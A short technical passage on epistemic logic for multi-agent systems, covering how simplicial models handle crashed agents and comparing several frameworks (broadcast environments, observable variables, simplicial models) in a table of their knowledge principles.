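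Agents that crash are harder to represent. If one of three agents may crash and the others can detect this, the global states after a crash are edges instead of triangles, because the crashed agent no longer has a local state. The crashed agent's atoms then have no vertex to determine their truth values, so it is unclear whether a formula about another agent's knowledge of these atoms should be true. *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators* (2025) addresses this problem with a language whose knowledge operators can contain variables for agents. *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (2026) keeps the standard definition of knowledge and adds an operator for secrecy.

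### Comparison with broadcast environments

The table uses the broadcast environments of Lomuscio and colleagues. For simplicial models, it uses the version in which atoms belong to vertices and every facet includes all agents.

| Framework | Who sees actions | Can one atom describe several agents? | Extra principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast environments | Everyone sees external actions; nobody directly sees internal ones | Yes | WD, if the environment is homogeneous and agents have synchronous perfect recall |
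| Visibility, perception and knowledge | Depends on vis and see | Yes | Sφ → Vφ; others depend on the agent's architecture |
| Observable variables | Only agents that observe a variable recording the action | Yes | K_i p ∨ K_i ¬p for each p that agent i observes |
| Public-action game structures | Everyone sees all actions | Yes | The latest joint action is common knowledge |
| Simplicial models | The basic model has no actions | No | K_a p_a ∨ K_a ¬p_a and φ → Dφ; also WD if every combination of local states occurs |
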